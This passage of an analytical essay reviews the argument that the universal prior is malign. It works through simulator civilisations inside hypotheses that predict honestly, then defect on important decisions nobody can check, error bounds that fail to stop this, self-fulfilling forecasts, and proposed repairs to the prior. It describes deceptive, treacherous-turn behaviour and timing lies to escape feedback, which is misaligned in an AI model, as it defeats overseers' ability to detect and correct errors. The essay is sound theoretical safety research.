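| Information in the observations before an important decision | At least a megabyte | About 8 million | A guess |
| Share of universes with a favourable version of the prior | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 | A guess |
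| Share of decisions that are important | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | A guess, which Xu calls conservative |

Only the first figure comes from actual programs, and even that depends on the programming language. People competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. Xu takes the smallest because the inhabitants can concentrate on machines for which their universe has a short program, but this helps them only if the inductor uses such a machine. For the starting pattern, he cites a 10-cell pattern that can grow forever and a 12-cell pattern that replicates itself in HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life, but neither is close to intelligent life.

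To see how the figures combine, let H be the length of the honest hypothesis and C the cost of the inhabitants' universe with its output rule, both in bits. If the inhabitants spread their predictions over all sequences as the prior itself does, their hypothesis costs C + H, which is always worse than the honest one. Suppose instead that they concentrate on sequences that make up only a fraction 2^(−A) of the prior. Their hypothesis then costs

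C + H − A,

and is shorter than the honest one only if A is greater than C.

Xu's two fractions together give an A of 30 to 40 bits, while C for the Game of Life universe is 128 bits. On these figures alone, the honest hypothesis leads by 88 to 98 bits. But both are fractions only of inductors and decisions that already involve the universal prior. Very few of the sequences that one could read out of a universe ever reach such an inductor, and this rarity adds perhaps hundreds more bits to A.

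Xu's megabyte is meant to include this rarity, though he acknowledges "some cart-horse issues" with the figure. He infers that any surviving program must be at least a million bytes long, which would leave plenty of room for a universe that takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes. However, a much shorter program may produce a megabyte of raw observations. The honest hypothesis generates everything a camera records from the laws of physics, the initial conditions and the camera's location. The inhabitants cannot shorten this description by more than its entire length, H, so the argument depends on how long it is, which nobody knows.

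### Cohen's direct program

Cohen accepted that concentrating on important decisions would be a great advantage, but he doubted that this requires a civilisation. A program could make the same selection directly by sampling from the universal prior and keeping only sequences that matter to important decision-makers. Such a program would get the benefit of the anthropic update without containing agents that might lie.

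His best guesses for the civilisation were 18 bits for consequentialists to emerge, 18 for them to be ready by the time the output begins, 40 for a good guess at a controllable channel, 15 for the decision to imitate important sequences, and 5 for the decision to defect. These total 96 bits, against his guess of 30 for the direct program. The 66-bit difference would make the direct program more than 70 billion billion times as probable. During the discussion he lowered the figure for the channel from 40 to 25 bits, which still left a difference of 51.

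Cohen gave wide ranges for all these numbers. If every number for the civilisation is at the bottom of its original range, the total is 47 bits, whereas the direct program could take as many as 100. His guesses therefore allow either one to be shorter.

Christiano had argued in 2016 that describing a universal prior within itself usually takes many bits, and that specifying consequentialists takes far fewer. Cohen thought that the civilisation would face the same overhead. Christiano then compared two programs. One directly searches many universes for important predictions, and the other searches for a pattern that a civilisation had made conspicuous on purpose, like a beacon. He thought it extremely likely that the beacon would be easier to specify. Cohen tentatively estimated that the two descriptions would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He also estimated that the decisions to imitate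 and to defect would take 20 bits together, which means that about one civilisation in a million would go through with the plan. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not indefensible.

Christiano seems to have shown that a hostile hypothesis could win, and Cohen that it need not. Settling the matter would require comparing program lengths, which neither could do.

### Many simulations of one world

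Wei Dai, whose mailing-list post of 2003 raised a similar worry about optimisers, gave a version of the argument that relies on the number of simulations. He offered it in reply to an earlier rebuttal by the researcher Cole Wyeth, and it appears in Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth calls the universe where people use the prior Predictoria, and the universe that wants to influence them Adversaria. Dai assumes that both have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. The program for the real Predictoria has length

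K(physics) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the planet),

where K is the length of the shortest description, given what comes before it. The program for a simulated Predictoria has length

K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the simulation).

Adversaria needs no separate description of its people or machines, since they arise from its starting conditions. Dai pictures each simulation as a full-scale physical copy of Predictoria with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. If there are a trillion copies, each with about the same weight as the original, together they have a trillion times its weight, an advantage of 40 bits. Predictoria's inductor should then constantly predict departures from normal physics.

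A trillion copies help only if each is about as easy to specify as the original planet. This is plausible if the program uses coordinates, because a copy's coordinates need not be longer than the original's. But the copies appear late in Adversaria's history, and a time a thousand times later takes about 10 more bits to specify, unless it is a round number or the program can recognise the moment by some simple event.

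The simulators can also maintain their weight over time by stopping each copy once they have altered events in it and reusing the computing power for a new copy that matches Predictoria's history so far. Dai also has to assume that civilisations like Predictoria's quite often become like Adversaria's, though those that do can run enough copies to make up for many that don't.

Wyeth had been sceptical because he thought of the universal prior as a correct way to reason. If it gave serious weight to being in a simulation, then perhaps people should too, and there was no attack. He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded by the point that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its prior does not favour observations from a robot or a brain over those from a random cloud of dust,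 so it assigns a low probability to its observations coming from a robot or a brain. Simulators who care only about decision-makers would explain why they do, whereas an embedded predictor would already expect this without the simulators.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for intelligent design, in which someone thinks it unlikely that they would be a thinking being rather than a rock, and concludes that a thinking creator made them. He had expected Occam's razor to rule out such reasoning, but now thinks the universal prior gives it more weight than people might.

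Wyeth still lists many things that would have to be true. Adversaria must be computationally simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without special code, probably quite early. That life must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. It needs a lot of computing power, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators that it can hardly reason about. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, yet also able to reason about Adversaria.

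The Adversaria hypothesis also loses weight over time. Adversaria would naturally target moments with a short description, but there are only so many short descriptions, so such moments eventually become rare. If nothing strange happens at them, Predictoria slowly learns that it isn't in a simulation where anyone intervenes. This could take many years, and fear of Adversaria might affect important decisions in the meantime. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

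### How much depends on the universal prior

Nobody can run the ideal inductor, so it matters whether the argument needs it. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) thinks it does not. He considers the part about Solomonoff induction "not particularly load-bearing" and offers a more general argument that he finds easier to understand.

In a review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy had also treated Solomonoff induction as inessential to the argument. She tells a story about a highly intelligent being that wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It studies which civilisations are likely to exist and concludes that simulators would have a reason to create exactly its point of view, so it tries to please them instead of the wizards. In her account,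 the danger arises for any agent that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough about other civilisations. She therefore expects the danger to affect neural networks too.

One commenter found it hard to imagine believing such an argument with more than 95 per cent confidence. Kosoy answered that this was only because nobody yet knows much about which civilisations exist. If the tastes of simulators were the only explanation for the exact value of a physical constant, she argued, it would be rational to take the simulators seriously. Her example shows that manipulation can be difficult to tell from good evidence, which was the point behind Wyeth's original scepticism.

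A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent could protect itself by refusing to do what such simulators want, since they would then have no reason to simulate it. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply this policy, and that a malign hypothesis would seem to it like a belief about the world. The reply is convincing for an agent that cannot tell where its beliefs come from, but an agent that explicitly considers that it might be in a simulation might still benefit from the policy.

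There is less agreement that the problem matters in practice. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*, and abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments* includes it in a collection of variations and responses. Christiano himself, replying to John Wentworth's review of Xu's post, agreed that the malignity of the universal prior was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He thought the difficulty came from a predictor being much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, which designers should want to avoid anyway. When Kosoy asked why, he answered that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly. Kosoy objected that a predictor could use a theory about the attackers to work out what they would do, without running them. Christiano agreed that this was less wasteful, but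 still thought it a worse way to learn about the world than learning the attackers' lessons directly.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect well-designed predictors to avoid the worst case, but it doesn't establish that designers will know how to build them. Wentworth separately objects that enough data would rule out malign hypotheses. His objection depends on what the inductor's error guarantees cover.

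### Unintended optimisers in a system that only predicts

The designers of a Solomonoff inductor choose a universal machine and a weighting to get accurate predictions. Any civilisations in the hypotheses are a by-product of considering every program, so they are unintended optimisers, even if the designers had read Christiano and expected them. They can arise even though the inductor only predicts, because an accurate prediction may require a great deal of problem-solving, which a program's inhabitants can do.

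The hypothesis itself is less clearly a mesa-optimiser. A program that applies the rules of the Game of Life does not search for anything, and the optimisers are the creatures in it. Christiano describes small agents inside a larger computation, whereas Hubinger and colleagues warned against imagining a small agent inside a trained network. Xu agreed with a commenter who called the scenario a special case of dangerous mesa-optimisers. That classification fits Demski and Garrabrant's broad definition, at least for the civilisation, because the civilisation's work makes the hypothesis predict well.

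A deceptively aligned network behaves well to protect its objective, which training can change. These adversaries have a different reason. An inductor changes only the weight of a hypothesis, so the inhabitants' values are safe whatever they predict. They behave well to keep their influence, since a single lie may use up most of it. They also have to plan without contact with the inductor, because no signal from it enters their universe. The civilisation in Christiano's story broadcasts indefinitely without finding out whether anyone was listening.

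## What error guarantees leave open

With the universal prior, an inductor's total log loss never exceeds that of any given hypothesis by more than the number of bits in that hypothesis's prior weight. An inductor loses accuracy when it follows a false prediction, so this bound limits how much a civilisation inside a hypothesis can add to the inductor's total error. It does not rule out malign hypotheses, because it does not limit the loss on any single prediction.

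### Ten bits at the wrong moment

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a malign one has 2⁻⁹⁰. Both have assigned probability 1 to every bit observed so far, and the observations have ruled out all other hypotheses. The malign hypothesis is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as the true one. More data will not change these odds as long as the two hypotheses make the same predictions.

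Suppose someone has to make an important decision that depends on the next bit. The true hypothesis predicts a 1 and the malign one predicts a 0. The inductor gives the correct answer a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent, so the person relying on it makes the wrong decision.

Before that bit, the inductor had given the whole sequence a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ + 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so its total loss was just under 90 bits. The mistake adds log₂ 1,025, or just over 10 bits, and brings the total to exactly 100. The true hypothesis has zero loss, so the bound is also 100 bits. The guarantee holds, and the inductor permanently rules out the malign hypothesis, but only after the decision.

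The bound does limit how often this can happen. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of 1/1,024 or less adds at least 10 bits of loss, so an inductor whose total loss is bounded by 100 bits can make at most ten of them. However, a malign hypothesis could do subtler damage with less loss. If it gives each outcome a probability of a half at the decisive bit, the inductor gives the truth a probability of 513/1,025, where the true hypothesis alone would have given it 1. This adds only about one bit of loss, and the malign hypothesis is still 512 times as probable as the true one. It could do this ten times before the two became equally probable, although the effect would weaken towards the end.

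The situation is worse if nobody ever checks the decisive prediction. Suppose a government asks whether a proposed dam would fail. The inductor predicts that it would, and the government abandons the project. Nobody can then observe whether the prediction was right, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 and the recorded loss stays just under 90 bits. The same hypothesis can mislead the government about every later dam it decides not to build. The bound does not limit the number of such mistakes, because it adds up losses only over bits that the inductor observes.

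In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader argued that the bound also holds for a computable inductor, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and saw this as a reason not to expect such a predictor to have goals of its own. Another replied that mesa-optimisers can stay well below the bound and choose when to make their false predictions, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule them out. The example supports the second reader, because limiting the programs to a finite set makes the inductor computable but doesn't change the arithmetic.

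### Predictors that are only nearly ideal

A trained network at best approximates the ideal inductor, and this weakens the guarantee in unusual circumstances. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average log loss, over environments drawn from the prior, is at most η bits worse than that of the ideal mixture. They measure its error by squaring the difference between predicted and true probabilities and adding up the squares. In an environment of prior weight w, the total is at most about 1.1 times

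log₂(1/w) + η/w.

The ideal mixture needs only the first term of the bound. That term is 100 for the true hypothesis in the example. But even if η is only a thousandth of a bit, the second term is more than 10²⁷, so the bound is useless in practice.

The second term reflects errors that a nearly ideal predictor can make, not just a weakness of the proof. Li and Teng take an opening sequence that has a low probability q under the ideal mixture but always occurs in one particular environment. They replace the N predictions after that opening with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the average added loss is at most qN bits. If q is one in a million and η is a hundredth of a bit, the predictor can make 10,000 useless predictions in a row and still count as nearly ideal. Confidently false predictions, like the one in the example, add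 about 10 bits each, so the predictor can make about 1,000 of them.

The extra error, averaged over environments according to the prior, is only of order η, so a test that samples environments from the prior would show almost no sign of the failure. A predictor can therefore have nearly perfect average performance and still defect in rare circumstances. The result does not suggest that trained networks contain adversaries, since too little training on rare cases could produce the same errors.

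An agent that plans with such a predictor can increase the error, because its plans determine which predictions it needs. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026), the extra error can also grow in proportion to a factor κ, which compares how often the agent reaches a situation in use with how often training reached it. If the agent always opens with an action that training tried once in a thousand episodes, κ is at least 1,000. The environment's low prior weight can multiply the error further, but it adds no penalty if nothing the agent observes beforehand helps to identify the environment.

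In the extreme case Suwandi identifies, a predictor has no excess training loss. It must then agree with the ideal mixture in every situation training can produce, but the training objective does not constrain its predictions anywhere else. Because a planner tends to favour branches where its model is too optimistic, the plan that looks best may lead to a situation that training could not produce.

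### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth thought the guarantees were stronger than Xu's account of the malign prior suggested. Xu had argued that agents inside a hypothesis cannot predict well in every world, so they specialise in the worlds they want to influence. In his review, Wentworth replied that specialising does not help, because with enough data no computable method can beat Solomonoff induction in *any* computable world. Agents who distort predictions will eventually lose their position, and in the long run they have "zero degrees of freedom" to exploit. He concluded that the problem should disappear if people give the inductor enough data before they ask it for anything, though he noted that nobody can calculate how much is enough.

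As a statement about the long run, this is consistent with the example, where the malign hypothesis loses all its weight the first time an observation contradicts it. The practical advice is less secure, because data collected before anyone uses the inductor cannot include its first use. If the agents can recognise that first use, they can predict honestly until then, however long the preparation lasts.

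Wentworth then pointed out that the guarantee covers only computable worlds. Solomonoff induction is not computable, so the guarantee does not cover a world that contains another Solomonoff inductor or that reacts to the inductor's outputs. It fails for AIXI, for example, because AIXI's actions affect its later observations. Someone could also use a copy of the inductor to forecast the original's predictions and then make the opposite happen. The original would keep making mistakes, and many simple programs could outperform it.

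He inferred that malignity is more a property of Solomonoff induction in particular environments than of Solomonoff induction itself. He thought that malign agents among the hypotheses are not enough to make it malign without outside conditions such as a feedback loop. He did not think this made the problem unrealistic, since the real world is full of agents who react to predictions. But he expected the problem to go away once researchers could better handle reflection (reasoning about systems that reason about oneself) and embeddedness. On this view, malign hypotheses don't need to be studied as a separate problem.

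Wentworth is right that the environment matters. Agents gain nothing from a false prediction unless somebody acts on it, and once somebody does, the world depends on the inductor's output. But the harm can come before the guarantee fails. In the example, the guarantee covered the disastrous prediction, because the decisive bit would have been a 1 whatever the inductor predicted and no second inductor was involved. A better theory of reflection would extend the guarantee to more worlds, but it would still only guarantee something about total error.

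### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that it is enough for malign behaviour if people cannot get feedback on some important decisions and the malign agents can recognise which ones. The agents can then defect only on those decisions. He agreed that malignity would not matter if people could get feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe.

Christiano also doubted that a theory of reflection would remove the problem. Solomonoff induction could be replaced with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. This would let an inductor model a world containing inductors, but he thought the malign hypotheses would remain. He expected the same weakness in a creature that used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior, even in a computable universe. Kosoy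 thought her own proposal for handling embeddedness would remove the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage in simplicity but would not eliminate the hypotheses themselves.

Wentworth liked the idea of feedback but defined it more broadly, as the ability to tell which decision is correct. Designers with that ability can prepare suitable training data in advance, so it matters less whether feedback arrives during use or whether a single mistake would be catastrophic. The danger lies in any class of questions that a malign agent can recognise but whose right answers people cannot identify.

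Either version of the problem can occur without the other. A bank that turns down a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. But it can lend to a random sample of applicants before it relies on the predictor, to learn which forecasts are right. A predictor used to advise on whether a new law will leave people better off has the opposite problem. Plenty of data arrives after the law passes, but people may still disagree about whether the advice was correct. Wentworth's version covers this second problem, and he thought this version clarified why the designers' choice of objective matters.

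A further reply in the thread added that designers have to find the inputs on which the system would go wrong, as well as being able to judge its answers. They can look for these inputs by trying to provoke failures during training, or they can correct failures as they happen, provided that none is catastrophic. If they can do neither, the first bad input may be fatal, even though anyone could have answered it correctly. The bank's random sample would not expose a hypothesis that misleads only about loans large enough to ruin the bank. So Wentworth's definition states what the designers need to know, but Christiano's concern about catastrophe still stands.

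### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The feedback loops that Wentworth mentioned can cause trouble even without a malign agent. In Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a company is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that once everybody consults the machine, its answers will shape events. If it predicts that shares will rise, people will buy them and push the price up. Several predictions could each come true if the machine made them, and it has to give one.

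Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a numerical case. A newspaper publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. After publication, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication |
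|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |

A forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if publishing it makes it accurate. This example has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. If the newspaper starts at 50 per cent and keeps revising its forecast to match the probability that results from publishing it, the forecast falls towards 10 per cent. If the newspaper starts at 70 per cent, the forecast rises towards 90 per cent. Both end points are accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer 10 per cent.

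An error bound cannot distinguish an inductor that only predicts events from one that also helps to cause them. The bound holds even if the inductor influences which events occur, but it compares the inductor with other hypotheses only on the sequence that does occur. An inductor that correctly predicts a bank run therefore incurs no loss for having helped to cause it.

A forecaster that chose its figure to get the best expected score would serve the customers worse. With the logarithmic score, the best forecast for this bank is about 97 per cent, which leads to a probability of a run of about 94 per cent and an expected loss of 0.36 bits. The best low forecast, about 5.5 per cent, leads to a probability of about 8.6 per cent and an expected loss of 0.43 bits. The forecaster would therefore choose the high forecast, which makes the outcome easier to predict but slightly overstates the probability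 of a run.

The exaggeration is typical. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts do not influence events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule there are cases in which the only self-fulfilling forecast does not get the best score. In their simulations of a simple setting, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most earlier work assumes that forecasts do not influence events, an assumption McCarthy made explicit in 1956.

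An ordinary inductor reports the weighted average of its hypotheses and does not choose its forecasts for their effects, but it can still drift towards a self-fulfilling prediction. The discussion of Demski's story includes a small model of this. On each round the predictor announces A or B. If it announces A, then A happens 99 per cent of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that A has some fixed probability, estimates it from past results, and announces A with that probability. If it currently announces B half the time, B happens 50.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate shifts slightly towards B and the predictor announces B a little more often. The process can settle only when the predictor announces B every time.

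This predictor does not model its announcements as affecting anything, and a more sophisticated one might not either. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, imagines a machine whose model of the world includes a thing called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions. The machine could learn what people do after hearing those predictions without identifying the Predict-O-Matic as itself.

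A malign hypothesis could take advantage of the loop. In the two-hypothesis example, it lost all its weight because the next bit contradicted its false prediction. If its agents instead predict a bank run, and depositors believe them, the run may happen. The hypothesis then gains weight relative to an honest one that described how the bank would have fared without the forecast. The agents could use their influence more than once, as long as they wanted only things that their predictions could bring about.

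### Can computable beings aim at an uncomputable prior?

All this assumes that the agents can work out who is relying on them, and nostalgebraist's main objection is that they cannot. In Christiano's story, the agents search for universes where someone uses the universal prior to make decisions. But a universe where someone can really compute with the prior is uncomputable, so no being inside a computer program can simulate it. In a computable universe, people can use only an approximation of the prior. The agents could study that approximation, but the argument was about their weight in the prior itself, and nobody had shown that influence over one gives influence over the other.

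Approximations bring two further difficulties. First, a user's procedure has to run many programs, including the agents' own, so agents who simulate the user end up simulating themselves. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, because it also has to simulate galaxies and programs irrelevant to the question. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the user reads the agents' output, that moment may be in the agents' distant past. Second, people with real decisions to make prefer fast procedures, which would give little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything useful. nostalgebraist concluded that the agents cannot reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and have no influence over the practical procedures they can reason about.

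One commenter replied that a malign hypothesis only has to run a more efficient algorithm than the search that contains it, so the agents do not need to reproduce the user's whole search. The commenter compared this to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a replica of the government and its ten experts. The commenter conceded that an inductor that made the best possible use of its computing power would not have the problem, because no hypothesis inside it could predict better than the alternatives with the same amount of computation.

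nostalgebraist was not satisfied, because treating the agents' approximation as almost exact might hide the most important effects. Their comparison was with air flowing over a wing. The layer of air next to the surface is extremely thin, yet a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. An approximate prior inside a program would contain programs with cruder approximations of their own, and nobody knows what happens further down the series.

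The commenter pointed out that chess programs face a similar regress, since each player has to think about what the other is thinking. A program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and assumes random moves after that still plays quite well. Another participant answered with rock-paper-scissors, where the only stable prediction of a player's choice is a random one. Agents whose message depends on a forecast of that message might likewise be able to send only noise. The first commenter replied that many games are less extreme. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions are consistent with the forecast, the forecast has supplied 99 bits of information.

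These examples make it plausible that beings with limited computing power could aim at a more powerful search. None of them models the universal prior, and several people in the discussion said a formal model was missing. The objection is strongest against the literal story, in which a civilisation simulates users of the ideal inductor, and weaker in the case of a practical predictor whose designers have left room for a better algorithm inside it.

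Time limits alone would not remove that possibility. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that a limit on running time would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The error bound would then compare the inductor only with programs that run within the limit. The commenter thought the best of these programs might be another inductor, more efficient than the first and with a better prior. The bound could not establish whether this second inductor also had goals.

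Efficiency is also why Christiano conceded to Wentworth that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, since a predictor that runs something far cleverer than itself is wasting computing power. He added that simply removing the malign hypotheses from such a predictor would seem to make it even weaker, and so even less able to compete with other systems.

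## Changing the prior so that adversaries lose weight

Past data cannot separate a malign hypothesis from an honest one that has made the same predictions, so designers could look for a prior that gives the honest one more weight. Jessica Taylor examined several such changes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* and found a difficulty with each.

### Inductors that know they are in the world

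Agents inside a hypothesis get much of their advantage from the anthropic update, in which they concentrate on strings that feed into decisions. Taylor's first idea is to have the inductor make this update itself. A naturalised inductor treats itself as a physical object in the world it predicts. It considers the inductors that might exist, keeps those whose observations match its own, and predicts what they will observe next. The honest hypothesis then needs no extra code to explain why these particular observations reached an inductor, so the malign agents lose their advantage.

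Somebody would still have to invent such an inductor, and Taylor argued that it would be vulnerable to what she called simulation warfare. Alien civilisations could build their own naturalised inductors and feed them observations like those a laboratory on Earth would collect, followed by a manipulative message. If they built 999 of these inductors for every real laboratory, an inductor that gave equal weight to every inductor with the same observations as its own would assign the aliens' message a probability of 99.9 per cent.

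The aliens must be good at guessing what real inductors observe, but they don't need to know what any particular laboratory has seen. If their counterfeit observations occur with the same relative frequencies as real ones, the counterfeits will outnumber the real inductors by about 999 to 1, whatever the inductor has observed.

Taylor replied that even if we could exclude inductors that exist only inside a computer simulation, the aliens could use real planets instead. With many galaxies available, they could build "zoos" that resemble the planets where life evolves naturally, and use hidden nanobots to influence what people there say. If most sealed rooms like the one in her example are in zoos, the inductor should expect the words the aliens choose. Wei Dai's argument relied on similar copies of a planet, but he was attacking the ordinary universal prior, while Taylor's zoos also defeat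 a prior designed to be safer.

### Weighting by importance

People on the original Earth can still affect more of the universe than people in a zoo can. Taylor therefore considered weighting each inductor in proportion to how much of the universe depends on the decisions people make with it. Suppose people on the original Earth can influence a million stars, while those in each of 999 zoos can influence only one. The original Earth then has 1,000,000/1,000,999 of the weight, or 99.9 per cent.

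However, the designers have to decide what counts as important before the inductor has learned anything about the universe. Stars may be a poor measure, since some regions of space are more habitable than others. If the measure is wrong, the aliens can exploit it by giving each zoo access to a worthless region that counts for as much as a million stars under the measure. The real Earth's share then falls back to 0.1 per cent. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and reported that Christiano was too.

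One commenter on her post thought nobody needed to write down such a measure, because an agent that chooses actions for their consequences, and has the correct utility function, will give most attention to the cases where its actions matter most. If it might be on the real Earth or in a zoo, and can achieve much more on the real Earth, it should act as if it is there. However, this fixes only the agent's decisions. The agent may still believe it is probably in a zoo, so someone who only wanted a forecast would still get the aliens' message.

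The commenter also recognised that the agent has to get its utility function from somewhere. It might infer the function by watching a human teacher, but then it would have to predict the teacher, and the aliens could corrupt those predictions. Another participant agreed that learning from a teacher only moves the problem to another level.

The same commenter suggested a more direct way to give the honest hypothesis more weight. The complexity measure could count a reference to the agent's own source code as very few bits. A hypothesis could then specify the agent's location as the place in the universe where that code is running, which might take far fewer bits than describing one computer's position.

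### Removing the link to one observer's data

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, develop a formal theory of naturalised induction that also locates an agent by its code. Their target is the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that picks out one camera and translates the state of the matter there into pixel values. They think it probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

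A simulator can exploit the length of the bridge rule. In their example, a superintelligent agent called Mu lives in a hypothetical universe and simulates the surroundings of an AI called Kappa. Mu arranges the simulation so that Kappa's observations are easy to read out. If the bridge rule for the simulation is 500 bits shorter than the one for the real world, and the hypotheses are otherwise equally long, Kappa will consider the simulation 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the real world. Mu can then choose when the simulation departs from reality, and so induce Kappa to do something irreversible. This works only if Kappa understands Mu's motives in some detail.

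Bridge rules also cause trouble without any adversary. "All the pixels go black" is a simple event in terms of camera data, so a hypothesis can include an exception for it, such as the laws of physics changing afterwards, without becoming much more complex. An agent like AIXI would therefore be very unsure what will happen after someone throws a towel over its camera. In physical terms, a towel on a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter, and nobody would expect physics to depend on it.

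In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the physical universe together with the outputs of programs, and it has no bridge rule. Instead, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs that universe runs. An agent locates itself by finding which inputs the universe runs the agent's code on. If the universe runs that code on the input "red room", some copy of the agent is seeing a red room.

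Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical facts determine the program's output. This test is useful only if the output was uncertain to begin with. For example, Kosoy explained to a reader that the universe is always running 2 + 2. The theory therefore represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions, which is the "infra-Bayesian" part of its name.

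Under the theory, an agent's preferences may depend only on which computations the universe runs and on their outputs. Running more computations must never make things worse, at least if the outputs stay fixed. The destruction of the universe is then the worst possible outcome, and creating another world can never do net harm, yet people can easily imagine fates worse than destruction. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

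In a discussion with Kosoy under John Wentworth's review, Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses, but he doubted that it would eliminate the problem. Kosoy answered that it would at least make the problem easier for methods that act only when the agent is confident. Christiano replied that such methods fail if malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability. The honest hypothesis must therefore come within about 30 bits of them, since 2³⁰ is about a billion, and he did not think that handling embeddedness would achieve this by itself.

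Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could still explain better than the true one when only the laws of physics were left to explain. She suspected a user and an AI who both reasoned this way would come to agree, but said she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of the theorem. Christiano thought any solution would need to start from decisions, because malign hypotheses might dominate an agent's explanation of its own experiences without dominating its beliefs about what it values. But like the commenter on Taylor's post, he expected the weakness to return if the agent's values depended on a prediction of what some human would want.

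Kosoy asks a good question, because the largest known advantage of malign hypotheses comes from the bridge rule. But her theory evaluates an agent's policies and does not supply a separate predictor. Christiano remarked that anyone who wanted induction to work as a component of intelligent reasoning would need a quite different approach. Even if the theory succeeds, it solves the problem for a certain kind of agent, not for induction as a restricted case.

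### A penalty on computation

Taylor's last repair is based on the idea that predicting what a person in a room will say should not require considering aliens. It uses a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, so it should favour a model of the person alone over one that also includes the zoo and the aliens who built it.

If simulating the aliens' galaxy takes 10³⁰ times as many steps as modelling the person, Levin complexity penalises the zoo hypothesis by only about 100 extra bits, because it counts the logarithm of the running time. The zoo hypothesis can still get more weight if its program is more than 100 bits shorter. A prior that penalised each step, instead of the logarithm of the total, would give such a simulation almost no weight.

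Taylor did not expect even this to work, because a hypothesis could avoid the simulation by reasoning abstractly, as a person can, about how likely the Earth is to be in a zoo. She thought a program for such reasoning could be both short and fast. She was unsure how such programs would fit into a naturalised inductor, but thought it would be "pretty weird" if combining the two repairs solved the problem.

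A commenter did not follow this step, because the abstract reasoner would seem to need a simulation of the aliens after all to predict what they will send. The commenter also could not see how a zoo Earth with aliens controlling its data could have more weight than an Earth that nobody ever controls. They suggested that each zoo might have about the same weight as the real Earth, and that there might be so many zoos that together they have much more.

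I think these doubts weaken the step but don't refute it. An abstract reasoner that knew only that the Earth was probably in a zoo would spread its probability over many possible messages, which would spoil the forecast without letting the aliens steer it. The aliens can steer the forecast only if the reasoner works out roughly what they want and what they would say. Large numbers of zoos help less when the prior penalises computation. A trillion zoos add about 40 bits, which would not make up for the 100-bit penalty in the example above. But a reasoner that never simulates a zoo avoids that penalty, so the step depends on how precisely it can reason about aliens with little computation.

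### How long a tester has to watch

Short, fast programs might also be easier to trust after testing. A short program has less room for a hard-coded exception, and a fast one has less time to plan a treacherous turn. Testers could simulate the end of training repeatedly until they were satisfied that the system would behave the same way at the real end. Demski and Garrabrant show how long such testing could take with their example of a program that should print only 1s.

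For a program p, let W_p be the number of 1s it prints before its first 0. If p never prints a 0, W_p is infinite and the program is trustworthy. Let BB(L), a form of the Busy Beaver function, be the largest finite value of W_p among programs of length L. A tester who has seen more than BB(L) 1s from a program of length L can be certain that no 0 will follow. Fewer 1s would not be enough in the worst case, because some program of length L prints exactly BB(L) 1s and then a 0.

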